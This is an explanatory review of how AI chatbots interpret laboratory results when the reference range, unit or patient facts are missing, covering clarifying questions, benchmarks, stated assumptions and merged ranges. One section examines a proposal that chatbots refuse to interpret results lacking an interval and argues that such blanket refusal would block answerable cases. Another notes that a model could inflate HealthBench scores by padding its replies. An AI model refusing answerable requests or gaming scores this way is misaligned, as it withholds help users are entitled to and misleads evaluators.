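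When the laboratory is unknown, the model can look up only a general range. In 2024, Wang and colleagues built Lab-AI to look up such ranges. They collected the "Normal Results" sections of the test pages on MedlinePlus, a health website run by the US National Library of Medicine. When a user asks for a test's normal range, the system retrieves the two closest entries. GPT-4 Turbo then identifies which facts about the patient the range depends on and generates multiple-choice questions about them. Once the user answers, the system gives the matching range.

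The researchers evaluated the two steps separately on 68 medical tests, 30 of which had different ranges for different patients. In the first step, they compared the facts the model listed with those that mattered according to MedlinePlus. Precision (P) is the share of listed facts that were correct, recall (R) is the share of correct facts that the model listed, and the F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). In the second step, they gave the model the patient's details and asked for the range.

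| | GPT-4 Turbo alone | GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.632 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.688 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.659 | 0.95 |
| Correct ranges, of 151 | 58 (38.4%) | 150 (99.3%) |

The 99.3% mostly shows that the system could copy from the right page. Wang and colleagues counted a retrieved range as correct if it matched MedlinePlus, the same source the system had retrieved it from. For the model without retrieval, they accepted a match with any of several reputable sources. They didn't compare the ranges with those of any patient's own laboratory. A woman with a haemoglobin of 115 g/L who entered her sex into Lab-AI would get a general range for women, but she wouldn't learn whether her laboratory's lower limit was 110 or 120.

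The researchers also used MedlinePlus to decide which facts were relevant. Its page on aldolase, a muscle enzyme, mentions a slight difference between men and women but gives one range, so they counted sex as irrelevant. Even with retrieval, the model sometimes missed a relevant fact. The range for progesterone depends on sex, pregnancy and the phase of the menstrual cycle, but the model left out sex, so it could have asked male users about their menstrual cycle.

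A general web search has the same limitation as Lab-AI, because the reference range it finds may not be the one that applies to the user. Su and Cardie also found that retrieved text makes models even less likely to ask the user for missing context.

### What makes a clarifying question good

A clarifying question is worth asking if the user's answer could change the verdict or the advice, and the user can find that answer and give it in a few words. Many reasonable-sounding questions fail this test. A model might ask the following questions in response to "My testosterone is 20, is that normal?"

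| Question | Could the reply change the verdict? | Can the user answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Which assay was used?" | Only in borderline cases | Rarely |
| "Can you tell me more about your health?" | Possibly | Yes, but they won't know what to include |
| "What are your age and sex?" | Yes | Yes, in a few words |
| "What range and units are printed next to your result?" | Yes | Yes, if they have the report |

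When a patient asks about a troponin result, the model should ask for the reference range printed with it. A laboratory scientist might ask which assay was used, which would be the right question for troponin, but most patients have never heard the word "assay". The printed range gives most of the same information, and the user only has to copy it.

"What range and units?" is two questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people found such "double-barrel" questions harder to answer concisely. The difficulty should matter less here because the range and the units are usually on the same line.

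A user who doesn't have the lab report needs an easier question. "Was it ng/dL or nmol/L?" may help them remember the unit when "What was the unit?" would not. Lab-AI's multiple-choice format has the same advantage.

### What users think of being asked

Sayres and colleagues at Google ran four studies in 2025 with 163 people in total. Each participant brought a health question of their own, such as the cause of their headaches or the side effects of a medicine. The first three studies were interviews in which 33 people tried different chatbots while researchers watched.

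In the first study, one chatbot answered immediately and then asked questions. The other had instructions to ask at least four questions before it answered. Eight of the ten participants preferred the chatbot that asked questions first. One participant said that using it felt more like talking to a doctor.

In the second study, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's clarifying questions. Some hadn't noticed them, because the answers were long and the questions came sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Others thought the questions were rhetorical. One took them as "just questions for me to ask myself and to think about". The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the conversation and the clarifying questions in the main column.

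The fourth study was a randomised comparison with 130 American adults. Everyone used both chatbots, in random order, for at least three minutes each. One was the question-asking version, called Wayfinding AI, and the other was the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was based on. Wayfinding AI asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. Participants rated each chatbot separately and then compared the two:

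| Measure | Satisfaction with Wayfinding AI | Direct comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Higher | Preferred |
| Relevance of its questions | Higher | Preferred |
| Tailoring to the person's situation | Higher | Preferred |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Higher | Preferred |
| Efficiency | Higher | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
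| Choice for a future topic | Not asked | No clear preference |

People thought the chatbot that asked questions was more helpful and better tailored to them, but they weren't clearly more likely to choose it next time (last row).

Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and these measures don't show it, since a wrong answer can feel well tailored. When one participant wanted to understand a recent test result, Wayfinding AI asked about recent infections, surgery or injuries. The participant's reply might help to explain an abnormal result, but it wouldn't establish whether the result was abnormal. The two chatbots also had different layouts, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the second column.

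Some indirect evidence suggests that better questions would improve accuracy. Sayres and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models identified conditions well from written medical scenarios. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios and consulted the same models, accuracy fell by more than half, to about the level of people without a model. Sayres and colleagues attribute the drop to people's difficulty supplying the necessary context.

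### HealthBench

*HealthBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models handle medical conversations, including whether they ask for context. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and another language model usually grades the responses. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum, with a negative total counted as zero.

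Two of HealthBench's seven themes directly concern unstated context. "Context-seeking" conversations lack an important clinical detail, and the model should notice and ask for it. "Global health" conversations test whether the model adapts its advice to the resources, norms and diseases of the user's part of the world. Physicians' criteria also give points for context awareness in the other themes.

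The criteria sometimes reward answering without asking for more context. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and losing oxygen. One criterion gives five points for a relevant reply that "does not seek unnecessary context", and another gives five for telling the clinician early and clearly to get emergency help. The company's own medical assistant earned the first five points but not the second. In another example, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information, and the criteria reward a hedged answer and a recommendation to see a professional.

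Overall scores rose quickly, from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for OpenAI's o3. But BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* reports that models generally did worse on completeness and context awareness than on accuracy or communication. The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* called context-seeking unreliable even in the best models of the time.

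A few months later, OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5 on the part of HealthBench that uses only criteria physicians agreed on. GPT-4o failed to adjust for the global health context 13.7% of the time, o3 6.2%, and GPT-5 with thinking 0.0%. The problem may not be solved, though, since GPT-5 scored only 46% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from all seven themes.

The most recent scores by theme are probably those in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER. They cover only two models, Google's open Gemma-4-31B and NAVER's medical version of it, which NAVER trained partly on conversations where the user withholds details. On HealthBench Hard, without extended thinking, they scored as follows:

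| | Gemma-4-31B | KMed-31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-seeking theme | 23 | 47 |
| Global health theme | 24 | 43 |
| Context awareness, all themes | 9 | 36 |
| Communication quality, all themes | 73 | 70 |
| Overall | 23 | 42 |

Training evidently helped, but even the better model earned less than half the available points for context-seeking. The difficult conversations were also hard for Claude Opus 5, a proprietary model in the same report, which scored 42 overall with thinking on.

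These scores also favour long replies, since a reply that covers more will meet more of the criteria. In one of NAVER's training experiments, a model scored 56 on HealthBench Hard, but only 4 after an adjustment for length. A model could therefore earn points on HealthBench by asking ten questions when one would be enough, though Google's second study suggests that real users might not answer any of them.

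*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, including what their laboratory results mean. OpenAI's panel of physicians compared its models' replies with those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, failed to seek needed context less often than the older models and the physicians did. It also failed less often to adapt to local healthcare. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison also shows that physicians sometimes overlook missing context.

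### When the user replies badly

Most tests of clarifying questions assume that the user replies helpfully. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when the user doesn't. They started with 1,020 ambiguous or incomplete requests, such as one for New York's weather forecast that doesn't give a day. For each request, they wrote a clarifying question and had a language model play six kinds of user in reply. The resulting 6,120 conversations are two or three turns long, and at each turn the model being tested has to choose between asking and answering.

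In Luo and colleagues' study, every request needs clarification on the first turn, and the ten models chose to ask between 53% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 89% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the time. Su and Cardie found a rate of about 1%, though for different models and questions. The most likely explanation is that Luo and colleagues presented asking as one of two options, whereas Su and Cardie only requested an answer. So a low rate of questions doesn't mean a model can't choose to ask.

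The correct choice on the second turn depends on the user. By the benchmark's rules, the model should answer if the user has given a precise reply or has refused to say more. It should ask again if the reply was vague, off the subject, contradictory or factually wrong. This is how often five of the models did the right thing:

| Model | Answered after a precise reply | Asked again after a vague reply | Asked again after a contradictory reply | Answered after a refusal |
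| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 96% | 97% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 95% | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 82% | 41% |
| o3 | 56% | 73% | 68% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 37% | 42% | 73% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as conversations get longer. The small Qwen model did this, but on this turn most of the others kept asking when they should have answered. Gemini asked again 85% of the time after the user had declined to say more, and about half the time after the user had given a precise reply. A model that asked every time would average 67% across the six kinds of user. Gemini averaged 72% and o3 averaged 64%, so neither was much better than that at choosing when to stop asking.

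The apparent decline over longer conversations is also doubtful. For all ten models, the reported second-turn score is almost exactly the first-turn score multiplied by the average accuracy after the user's reply. For o3, 71.8% × 64.2% gives the reported 46.1%. This suggests that a model got credit for the second turn only if it had chosen correctly on the first. Scores calculated this way fall with every turn even if the model's judgement stays the same.

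Some of the repeated questions may have been reasonable. Luo and colleagues did not record which facts each request needed, so a precise reply to one question may have left another fact missing. For example, if a user says that their testosterone result is in nmol/L, the model still needs to know the user's sex to interpret it.

The quality of the questions depended on the model and on what was missing. GPT-4.1 rated a sample of questions from 0 to 5, and its ratings correlated moderately with those of human judges (0.66). Models asked better questions when the missing detail was concrete than when they had to infer the user's goal. This should help with laboratory results, where the missing fact is nearly always concrete.

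Luo and colleagues also built a system, ClarifyAgent, that tracks which facts are still missing and predicts the kind of user. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered after 82% of refusals, up from 44%. But the system chose from the same six kinds of user used in the test, and real people are harder to classify.

### Asking or searching again

A model with a search tool can keep searching instead of asking the user. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, using DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step research tasks, mostly in Chinese. The researchers removed or altered details so that some steps had more than one plausible result, which created 463 ambiguous points, or about 2.2 per task. If the agent asks a suitable question, a simulated user gives it a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

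Nothing in the standard prompt mentioned ambiguity. These are the results for five of the eleven models:

| Model | Tasks correct | Questions per task | Questions that were on target | Questions that led to progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 0.84 | 93.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 0.81 | 87.8% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 0.58 | 92.0% | 88.3% |
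| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 0.61 | 78.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 0.07 | 94.7% | 89.5% |

Even the best models asked less than one question per task, although an agent that went wrong early may never have reached the later ambiguous points. The questions were mostly good. Qwen3.6-Max had the best record but asked fewer than 20 questions in the whole test, while MiniMax asked far more often and benefited less.

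Agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93.4% of the ambiguous points. Agents that guessed immediately got past 56.5%, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing got past 51.9%. Tao and colleagues think the repeated searches show that an agent had found several candidates and was unsure which was right, but failed to ask. The agents may also have searched more at harder points, which would lower their success rate whatever they did next. The advantage of asking is much larger than the difference between the two guessing groups, and it held for all nine models. It is probably an upper limit, however, because the simulated user always had the right clue.

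A model that searches for the normal haemoglobin range in women could find all seven of the Ontario reference intervals, but another search wouldn't show which laboratory the patient had used. The search results also wouldn't contain an obvious error to alert the model to the problem. In DiscoBench, agents detected false details, which clash with the search results, more easily than they detected that several results fitted the description.

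Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 40.8% to 53.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions and its accuracy fell slightly, to 38.9%.

### The case against asking

Asking the user delays the answer. In Google's randomised study, conversations about symptoms took an average of 4.96 turns with the question-asking chatbot and 3.29 with the ordinary one. Most people apparently didn't mind, since they were more satisfied with the efficiency of the question-asking chatbot. For other health questions, such as how to manage a known condition, the conversations didn't differ significantly in length.

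The delay caused by asking a question matters much more in an emergency. If someone reports a glucose of 30 and feels confused, the model should tell them to get emergency help before it asks whether the unit is mg/dL or mmol/L. The same principle applies to the tuberculosis case in HealthBench.

A fact may also help less if the model receives it late. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which models performed much worse when they received the details of a task over several turns instead of all at once. They also cite a study in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions. The small drop for Claude Opus 4.7 in DiscoBench is consistent with that study, although most models in DiscoBench improved.

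Users might plausibly give up and leave when a chatbot asks them questions, but the evidence for this is thin. Google's participants had signed up for a study and had been told to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot, so they were less likely to leave than someone checking a result on a phone. Within the study, people were more likely to change the subject or stop early with the ordinary chatbot. The clearest warning still comes from the second study, where people kept talking but ignored the questions. In a blog post about the work, Schaekermann and Sayres (2025) say that engagement drops when questions are irrelevant, badly worded or buried in long paragraphs.

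Some users don't know the missing fact. One person Google interviewed about searching for health information said they "throw all the words in there" and see what comes back. A person who heard "your vitamin D is 25" over the phone may have no report to check. Asking again won't help them, but the refusals in ClarifyMT-Bench suggest that many models would. A sensible limit for a laboratory result is one question about the report and perhaps one easier follow-up. The model should then answer as well as it can.

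In some settings, nobody can answer a clarifying question, so asking one has the same effect as a refusal. A program may send thousands of results to a model overnight, or a search engine may show a single AI-written summary with no chat box. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, a reply that asked a question counted as a format error.

Google's final prototype largely avoids this drawback by not making the user wait for an answer. Each turn includes the best answer possible from the information so far, along with up to three questions to help improve that answer. Users who leave, don't know the missing details or don't want to share them still get an answer.

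## Answering with a range, a stated assumption or one answer per case

A model can still give a useful answer when it can't get the missing fact or shouldn't make the user wait for it. It can give a range, list the answer for each case, or state an assumption and answer based on it. Any of these can mislead if the user can't tell what the answer depends on.

### What a range can mean

Suppose a model says that normal haemoglobin for women is "110–165 g/L". A range like this can mean three things:

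- the spread of healthy people's results, so that about 95% of healthy women fall inside it
- the spread of limits between laboratories
- the model's own uncertainty about the limits

This range runs from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit of the seven intervals that Ahmad and colleagues found on Ontario reports. But most readers would take it for the range of healthy women's results, because that is what "normal range" usually means. A woman with a haemoglobin of 112 g/L would then think her result was normal, although only 20 of the 129 women's referrals that came with a full interval had one that includes 112. The interval on 97 of them was 120–160 g/L.

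A reader can also mistake a range of possible limits for the normal range. If a model says that "the lower limit is 110–120", a woman with a result of 115 might think her result is normal, when that depends on her laboratory. It would be clearer to say that normal ranges for women start between 110 and 120 and end between 147 and 165, depending on the laboratory.

A range for healthy people also has to fit the population it is applied to. *CLSI-Derived Hematology and Biochemistry Reference Intervals for Healthy Adults*, a study in eastern and southern Africa, compared its participants' haemoglobin with an interval from the United States. That interval put 12.9% of the men and 16.5% of the women out of range, when it should exclude about 5%.

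A range can also express the model's own uncertainty, which would shrink with a better model, while the variation among healthy people would not. Models tend to make these ranges too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that the stated percentage barely affected how often GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer, which was 63% of the time for 90% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals.

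Other results are better. In the forecasting test *QuantSightBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained the correct value 79.1% of the time, the best score of any model. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how likely the guess was to be within a set number of years. Reasoning models gave an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%, while ordinary chat models gave 66.5% and scored 52.8%. The researchers chose the width of the range and the model only had to estimate its confidence in it, which may be easier than choosing the width.

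Hobor's and Epstein's groups both corrected the narrow ranges with conformal prediction. In the version Epstein and colleagues describe, researchers take questions with known answers, measure how far each answer lies outside the model's range, and widen later ranges by a margin that would have included nearly all of those answers. With 19 known answers and a 95% target, the margin equals the largest distance measured.

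This works for a single unknown number but not for a reference interval. Suppose a model puts women's limits at 120 and 155 g/L, and each could be off by 5 in either direction. The model can say that the lower limit is between 115 and 125 and the upper limit between 150 and 160, so only a result from 125 to 150 is certain to be within the limits. Widening the interval to 115–160 would make a result of 117 look normal, when it could be below the true lower limit.

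### Merging two intervals

A model that doesn't know the patient's sex might combine the hemoglobin intervals for men and women. Illustrative but realistic intervals are 13.5–17.5 g/dL (135–175 g/L) for men and 12.0–15.5 g/dL (120–155 g/L) for women. *Blood count reference intervals for the Brazilian adult population*, which uses a national survey, gives 132–167 g/L for men and 120–151 g/L for women.

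There are two ways to combine them. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the lower and upper limits for group i, then:

merged range = min(aᵢ) to max(bᵢ) = 120 to 175 g/L

shared range = max(aᵢ) to min(bᵢ) = 135 to 155 g/L

The merged range includes every result that is normal for at least one sex. A man's haemoglobin of 125 g/L falls within it, although that is 10 g/L below the lower limit for men.

A merged range can include results that are abnormal for everyone. The testosterone intervals for men and women, roughly 9–32 and 0.5–2.4 nmol/L, merge to 0.5–32 nmol/L. A result of 5 nmol/L is inside that range, but it is low for a man and high for a woman.

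The shared haemoglobin range, 135–155 g/L, includes only results that are normal for both sexes, so a model that presents it as the normal range will cause false alarms. If haemoglobin follows a bell curve in each sex, about half of healthy men have results outside this range, nearly all of them above it. So do about four in ten healthy women, most of them below it.

The two ranges are more useful together:

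| Result (g/L) | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 to 155 (inside the shared range) | Normal for either sex | Whether the person is well |
| 120 to 134 | Low for a man, normal for a woman | The verdict, until the model knows the sex |
| 156 to 175 | Normal for a man, high for a woman | The verdict, until the model knows the sex |
| Below 120 or above 175 (outside the merged range) | Abnormal for either sex | Whether the person is ill, and how seriously |

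A man whose haemoglobin has dropped from 170 to 140 g/L is still within the shared range, but he may well be losing blood. The shared range also reflects only the facts used to set it, and these intervals don't account for altitude.

A result outside the merged range doesn't prove illness either, because these limits aren't decision limits. How far a result is from the limit also depends on sex. A result of 118 g/L is just below the women's limit but 17 g/L below the men's.

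As more intervals are added, the merged range can only widen and the shared range can only narrow. The seven Ontario intervals for women still share 120–147 g/L, but those in the older survey by Friedberg and colleagues have no range in common.

### One answer per case

A case-by-case answer avoids these problems because it keeps the intervals separate. "135–175 g/L for men and 120–155 for women" is hardly longer than "120–175" and much more useful.

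Each yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of cases, so n unknowns give 2ⁿ. Suppose someone gives a haemoglobin result and asks whether they are anaemic. The model may not know whether the person is male, is pregnant, smokes, lives at high altitude, or had exercised or eaten just before the test. The last two can matter too, since Ahmad and colleagues cite studies in which exercise raised haemoglobin by 4.6 g/L for about two hours and a meal lowered it by 8%. Six unknowns give 2⁶ = 64 cases, or 48 after excluding those that are both male and pregnant, which is still too many to list in a useful answer.

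Most of these cases don't change the verdict on a particular result, so the model can work through all of them and report only the facts that change it. By the WHO cutoffs, a haemoglobin of 75 g/L means anaemia in every case, so the model can give one answer. At 145 g/L, nobody at sea level is anaemic, so the model can say "you're not anaemic, unless you live at high altitude". At 125 g/L, the verdict for a non-smoker at sea level depends on sex but not on pregnancy, so the model needs only two cases.

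A model should test unstated facts in combination, because two facts that don't change the answer separately may change it together. For example, a woman with a haemoglobin of 129 g/L is above the basic cutoff for anaemia, which is 120. Smoking raises the cutoff to 126 at most, and living at 1,200 metres raises it to 128, so neither fact alone would make her anaemic. If both apply and the adjustments are added together, the cutoff is at least 131 and she is anaemic. A model that tested each fact separately would drop both from the list of facts that affect the answer. There are only 64 combinations, so a short program can check them all.

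A model doesn't need to give a separate answer for every unknown, because a second test would deal with some of them. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that doctors repeat the blood test and take a careful history, and say the aim isn't necessarily to rule out every temporary influence. A model can give the same advice about meals and exercise in one sentence.

Even a short list takes some effort to read. Scherer, Witteman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Understanding of Test Results by Substituting (Not Adding) Goal Ranges*, asked more than 6,700 American adults to imagine having type 2 diabetes and a haemoglobin A1c goal of 6.5–7.5%. Among those shown a result of 6.2% in a table, 51% recognised that it was below their goal when the table showed only the goal range, compared with 44% when it also showed the standard range for healthy people. For a result of 8.2%, which was above both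 ranges, the extra range made no significant difference.

This is indirect evidence, since a case-by-case answer names the group each range belongs to. But *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 39 studies, also found that displays with several reference ranges often made results harder to interpret. A model should probably list at most two or three cases, and each should start with something the user can check, such as "If the unit is ng/mL".

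### Stating an assumption

A stated assumption is shorter than a list because the model picks one case and names it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, looked at how often research agents state their assumptions. These agents search the web in many steps and then write a long answer.

The Underspec-DR project began with three junior researchers who used an agent for two weeks and reworded their questions when the answers disappointed them. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question added information missing from the first. The added information included the scope (such as the period, place or population) in 45% of these pairs, a precise term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%.

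Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. Three agents answered both versions, and another model scored the answers against the complete question. With every kind of detail removed, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Where the researchers could check citations, these supported the agents' claims about as well as they had for the complete questions.

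So the agents were giving well-sourced answers to the wrong question. One original question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Nothing in the agents' instructions warned them that details might be missing. The researchers used a model to sort each response into one of three categories. "Ask" means that the agent asked the user for clarification, "Assume" that it stated an assumption and went ahead, and "Unaware" that it answered without any sign of noticing the gap. On a sample of 192 responses, the model's labels agreed closely with human ones. These are the shares for the questions that had lost the most detail:

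| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
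| | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Silent defaults were the most common response almost everywhere, and only GPT-5.4 asked with any regularity.

Wen and colleagues compared four conditions, with scope, terms, preferences or all three removed. Surprisingly, in three of the four, answers that stated an assumption ("Assume") lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the missing context ("Unaware").

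This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overlooked mild gaps, where they could guess what the user meant, and noticed the serious ones. That could produce a large difference in scores even if stating an assumption had no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that missing details lower the score by 10 points on each of 100 easy questions and by 40 points on each of 100 hard ones, whatever the agent does. If the agent states an assumption on 10 of the easy questions and 50 of the hard ones, those answers lose an average of 35 points and the rest lose about 21.

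The mix of benchmarks probably doesn't explain the result, because agents stated assumptions most often on DeepResearch Bench, where missing details did less harm than on ResearchQA. The more likely cause is that some questions within each benchmark were harder to guess. A proper test would give an agent the same questions with and without an instruction to state its assumptions.

The scores also don't count the main reason for stating an assumption, that the user can correct it. A wrong guess gets the same score whether or not the agent states it. For the user to catch a wrong assumption, it has to be specific and come near the start. "Assuming typical conditions" is too vague to check. If a wrong guess could hurt someone, the model should also say how the answer would change if the assumption is wrong, for example that 25 would be low if the unit were nmol/L.

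### Caveats

If a woman has a haemoglobin of 115 g/L, "Some laboratories set the lower limit at 110 and others at 120, so check the range printed next to your result" is a better caveat than "Ranges vary by laboratory". She can see from it that her result may count as low at one laboratory and normal at another, and she knows where to find the limit that applies to her. The general caveat is true, but she couldn't tell from it whether the variation affects her or what to do about it.

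A caveat that appears on nearly every answer doesn't help readers tell a safe answer from a doubtful one. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. When the question came from a patient or a caregiver, 95% of the answers recommended seeing a professional, which may be good advice each time.

We have little good evidence on whether people pay attention to general disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short advisory texts with a small disclaimer, a bold one, one at the top or none. The version they saw made no significant difference to how much they said the disclaimer had influenced them, and some took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. But the study is small, and its measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5,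 compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one.

Doubt expressed in an answer seems to affect whether people rely on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw the start of a model's answer to a geography question and chose whether to use it or look the answer up later. They relied more on confidently worded answers than on weakly or moderately confident ones. Hedging therefore helps only if it reflects real doubt, because a model that hedged every answer would also make people less likely to use its correct ones.

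A specific sign of a problem may work better than a general caveat. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A specific caveat is different from an inconsistency, but it also gives the reader a particular reason for doubt. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared general and specific caveats in answers about blood tests, so the case for specific ones rests mostly on common sense.

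Readers may be unable to act on even a specific caveat. In *Patient Challenges and Needs in Comprehending Laboratory Test Results*, 136 of 203 people surveyed were confused about some aspect of their results, such as the terminology or the reference range. Lustria and colleagues describe an experiment in which only 51% of 1,817 American adults recognised that a haemoglobin A1c of 8.4% was outside the range in a standard table. Many people would therefore be unable to follow the instruction "Compare your result with the printed range". The model can offer to make the comparison if the user copies out the numbers.

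### Two sample answers

Someone who asks "What is the normal range for haemoglobin?" hasn't given a result to assess, so a good answer gives a typical interval for each sex and explains what it means. The intervals below are from *Iron*, a background article for the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2023, and the pregnancy limits are from WHO.

> A typical hemoglobin range for adults is 130–170 g/L for men and 120–155 g/L for women who aren't pregnant (13.0–17.0 and 12.0–15.5 g/dL). About 95% of healthy people have results inside these limits. Laboratories set their own limits, which can differ by 10 g/L or so, so if you have a result, the range printed next to it is the one to use. If you're pregnant, that range should be one meant for pregnancy, when the lower limit drops to 105 or 110 g/L depending on the trimester. People who live at high altitude normally have higher levels. If you send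 me your result and the range beside it, I can tell you how they compare.

"My vitamin D is 25, is that low?" does need a verdict, and the unit decides it. There are only two cases, so the model can give both without waiting for a reply:

> It depends on the unit, which should be next to the 25 on your report. If the unit is ng/mL, 25 is enough for most people, though your report might still mark it as low because some laboratories use a stricter limit of 30. Experts don't fully agree on the limit. If the unit is nmol/L, 25 is low and you may be deficient, so it's best to contact your doctor about treatment. If you can't find the unit, the clinic or laboratory that gave you the result can tell you. American laboratories mostly use ng/mL and British ones nmol/L, but that isn't reliable enough to decide whether you need treatment.

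## Refusing to answer without the missing fact

A chatbot can also decline to answer until the user supplies the missing fact. In the abstract of their study, Meyer and colleagues recommend that developers train chatbots to refuse to interpret laboratory results that come without a reference interval, and restrict the chatbots to professional use for now. In the conclusion, they suggest more mildly that a chatbot open to the public should notice the missing interval and ask the user for it.

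### The argument for refusal

Meyer and colleagues don't set out their argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Reference intervals vary, so a result can be normal at one laboratory and abnormal at another.
2. Chatbots that have to supply the interval themselves do so inconsistently.
3. Users can't tell that the interval they were given is unreliable.
4. A wrong interval can produce a wrong verdict, which can harm the user.
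5. So a chatbot should refuse to interpret a result that comes without an interval.

Reference intervals vary between laboratories, but many results can be interpreted without knowing which interval applies. A haemoglobin of 75 g/L is low at any laboratory, and laboratories share decision limits for HDL cholesterol. A chatbot that followed the rule strictly would refuse to interpret either result.

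The evidence of inconsistency comes from three older OpenAI models, and the newest of them was much more consistent than the oldest. The premise would be stronger without mentioning consistency, because no matter how good a model is, it can't know which interval a laboratory printed unless it gets that information from somewhere.

Users can spot the problem if the reply begins "If your laboratory's upper limit is 40", but not if it gives only an interval. The third premise therefore counts against assuming a default without saying so, and refusing to answer is only one way to avoid that.

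The claim about harm is plausible, but nobody knows how large the harm is. Someone wrongly told that a result is normal could skip a follow-up appointment, and someone wrongly told that it is high could worry needlessly. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that outsiders can't measure such effects, because no record of them exists outside the company's platform and users have no way to report them. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that the answers are safe.

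Even if all four premises are true, they show only that answering with an unstated default is risky. The case for refusal also assumes that asking for the interval, or giving one answer per case, would be worse than refusing. Meyer and colleagues did not test this, since every prompt in their study demanded a bare interval, and their advice to prompt the user suggests that they don't really believe it.

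The extra premise is somewhat plausible. Many people have trouble comparing a result with a printed range, so some readers would probably pick the wrong branch of a conditional answer. But those readers would also struggle with a refusal that sent them back to their report.

### Google's withdrawn summaries

In January 2026, Google removed its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, for two searches about liver tests, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. One search asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and the other for "liver function tests". The Guardian had reported that AI Overviews gave ranges for liver tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

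The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, had identified the problem in early 2025. It feared that people with serious liver disease would think their results were normal and not go back to their doctor.

Google would not comment on individual removals. A spokesperson said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Google and its critics could both be right, because a range can be correct for the laboratory or population a website describes but wrong for the person reading it. Among CLSI's medical students, for instance, the upper limit for the liver enzyme ALT was higher for men than for women. Nationality probably matters mostly as a rough guide to which laboratory produced a person's results and which units it used.

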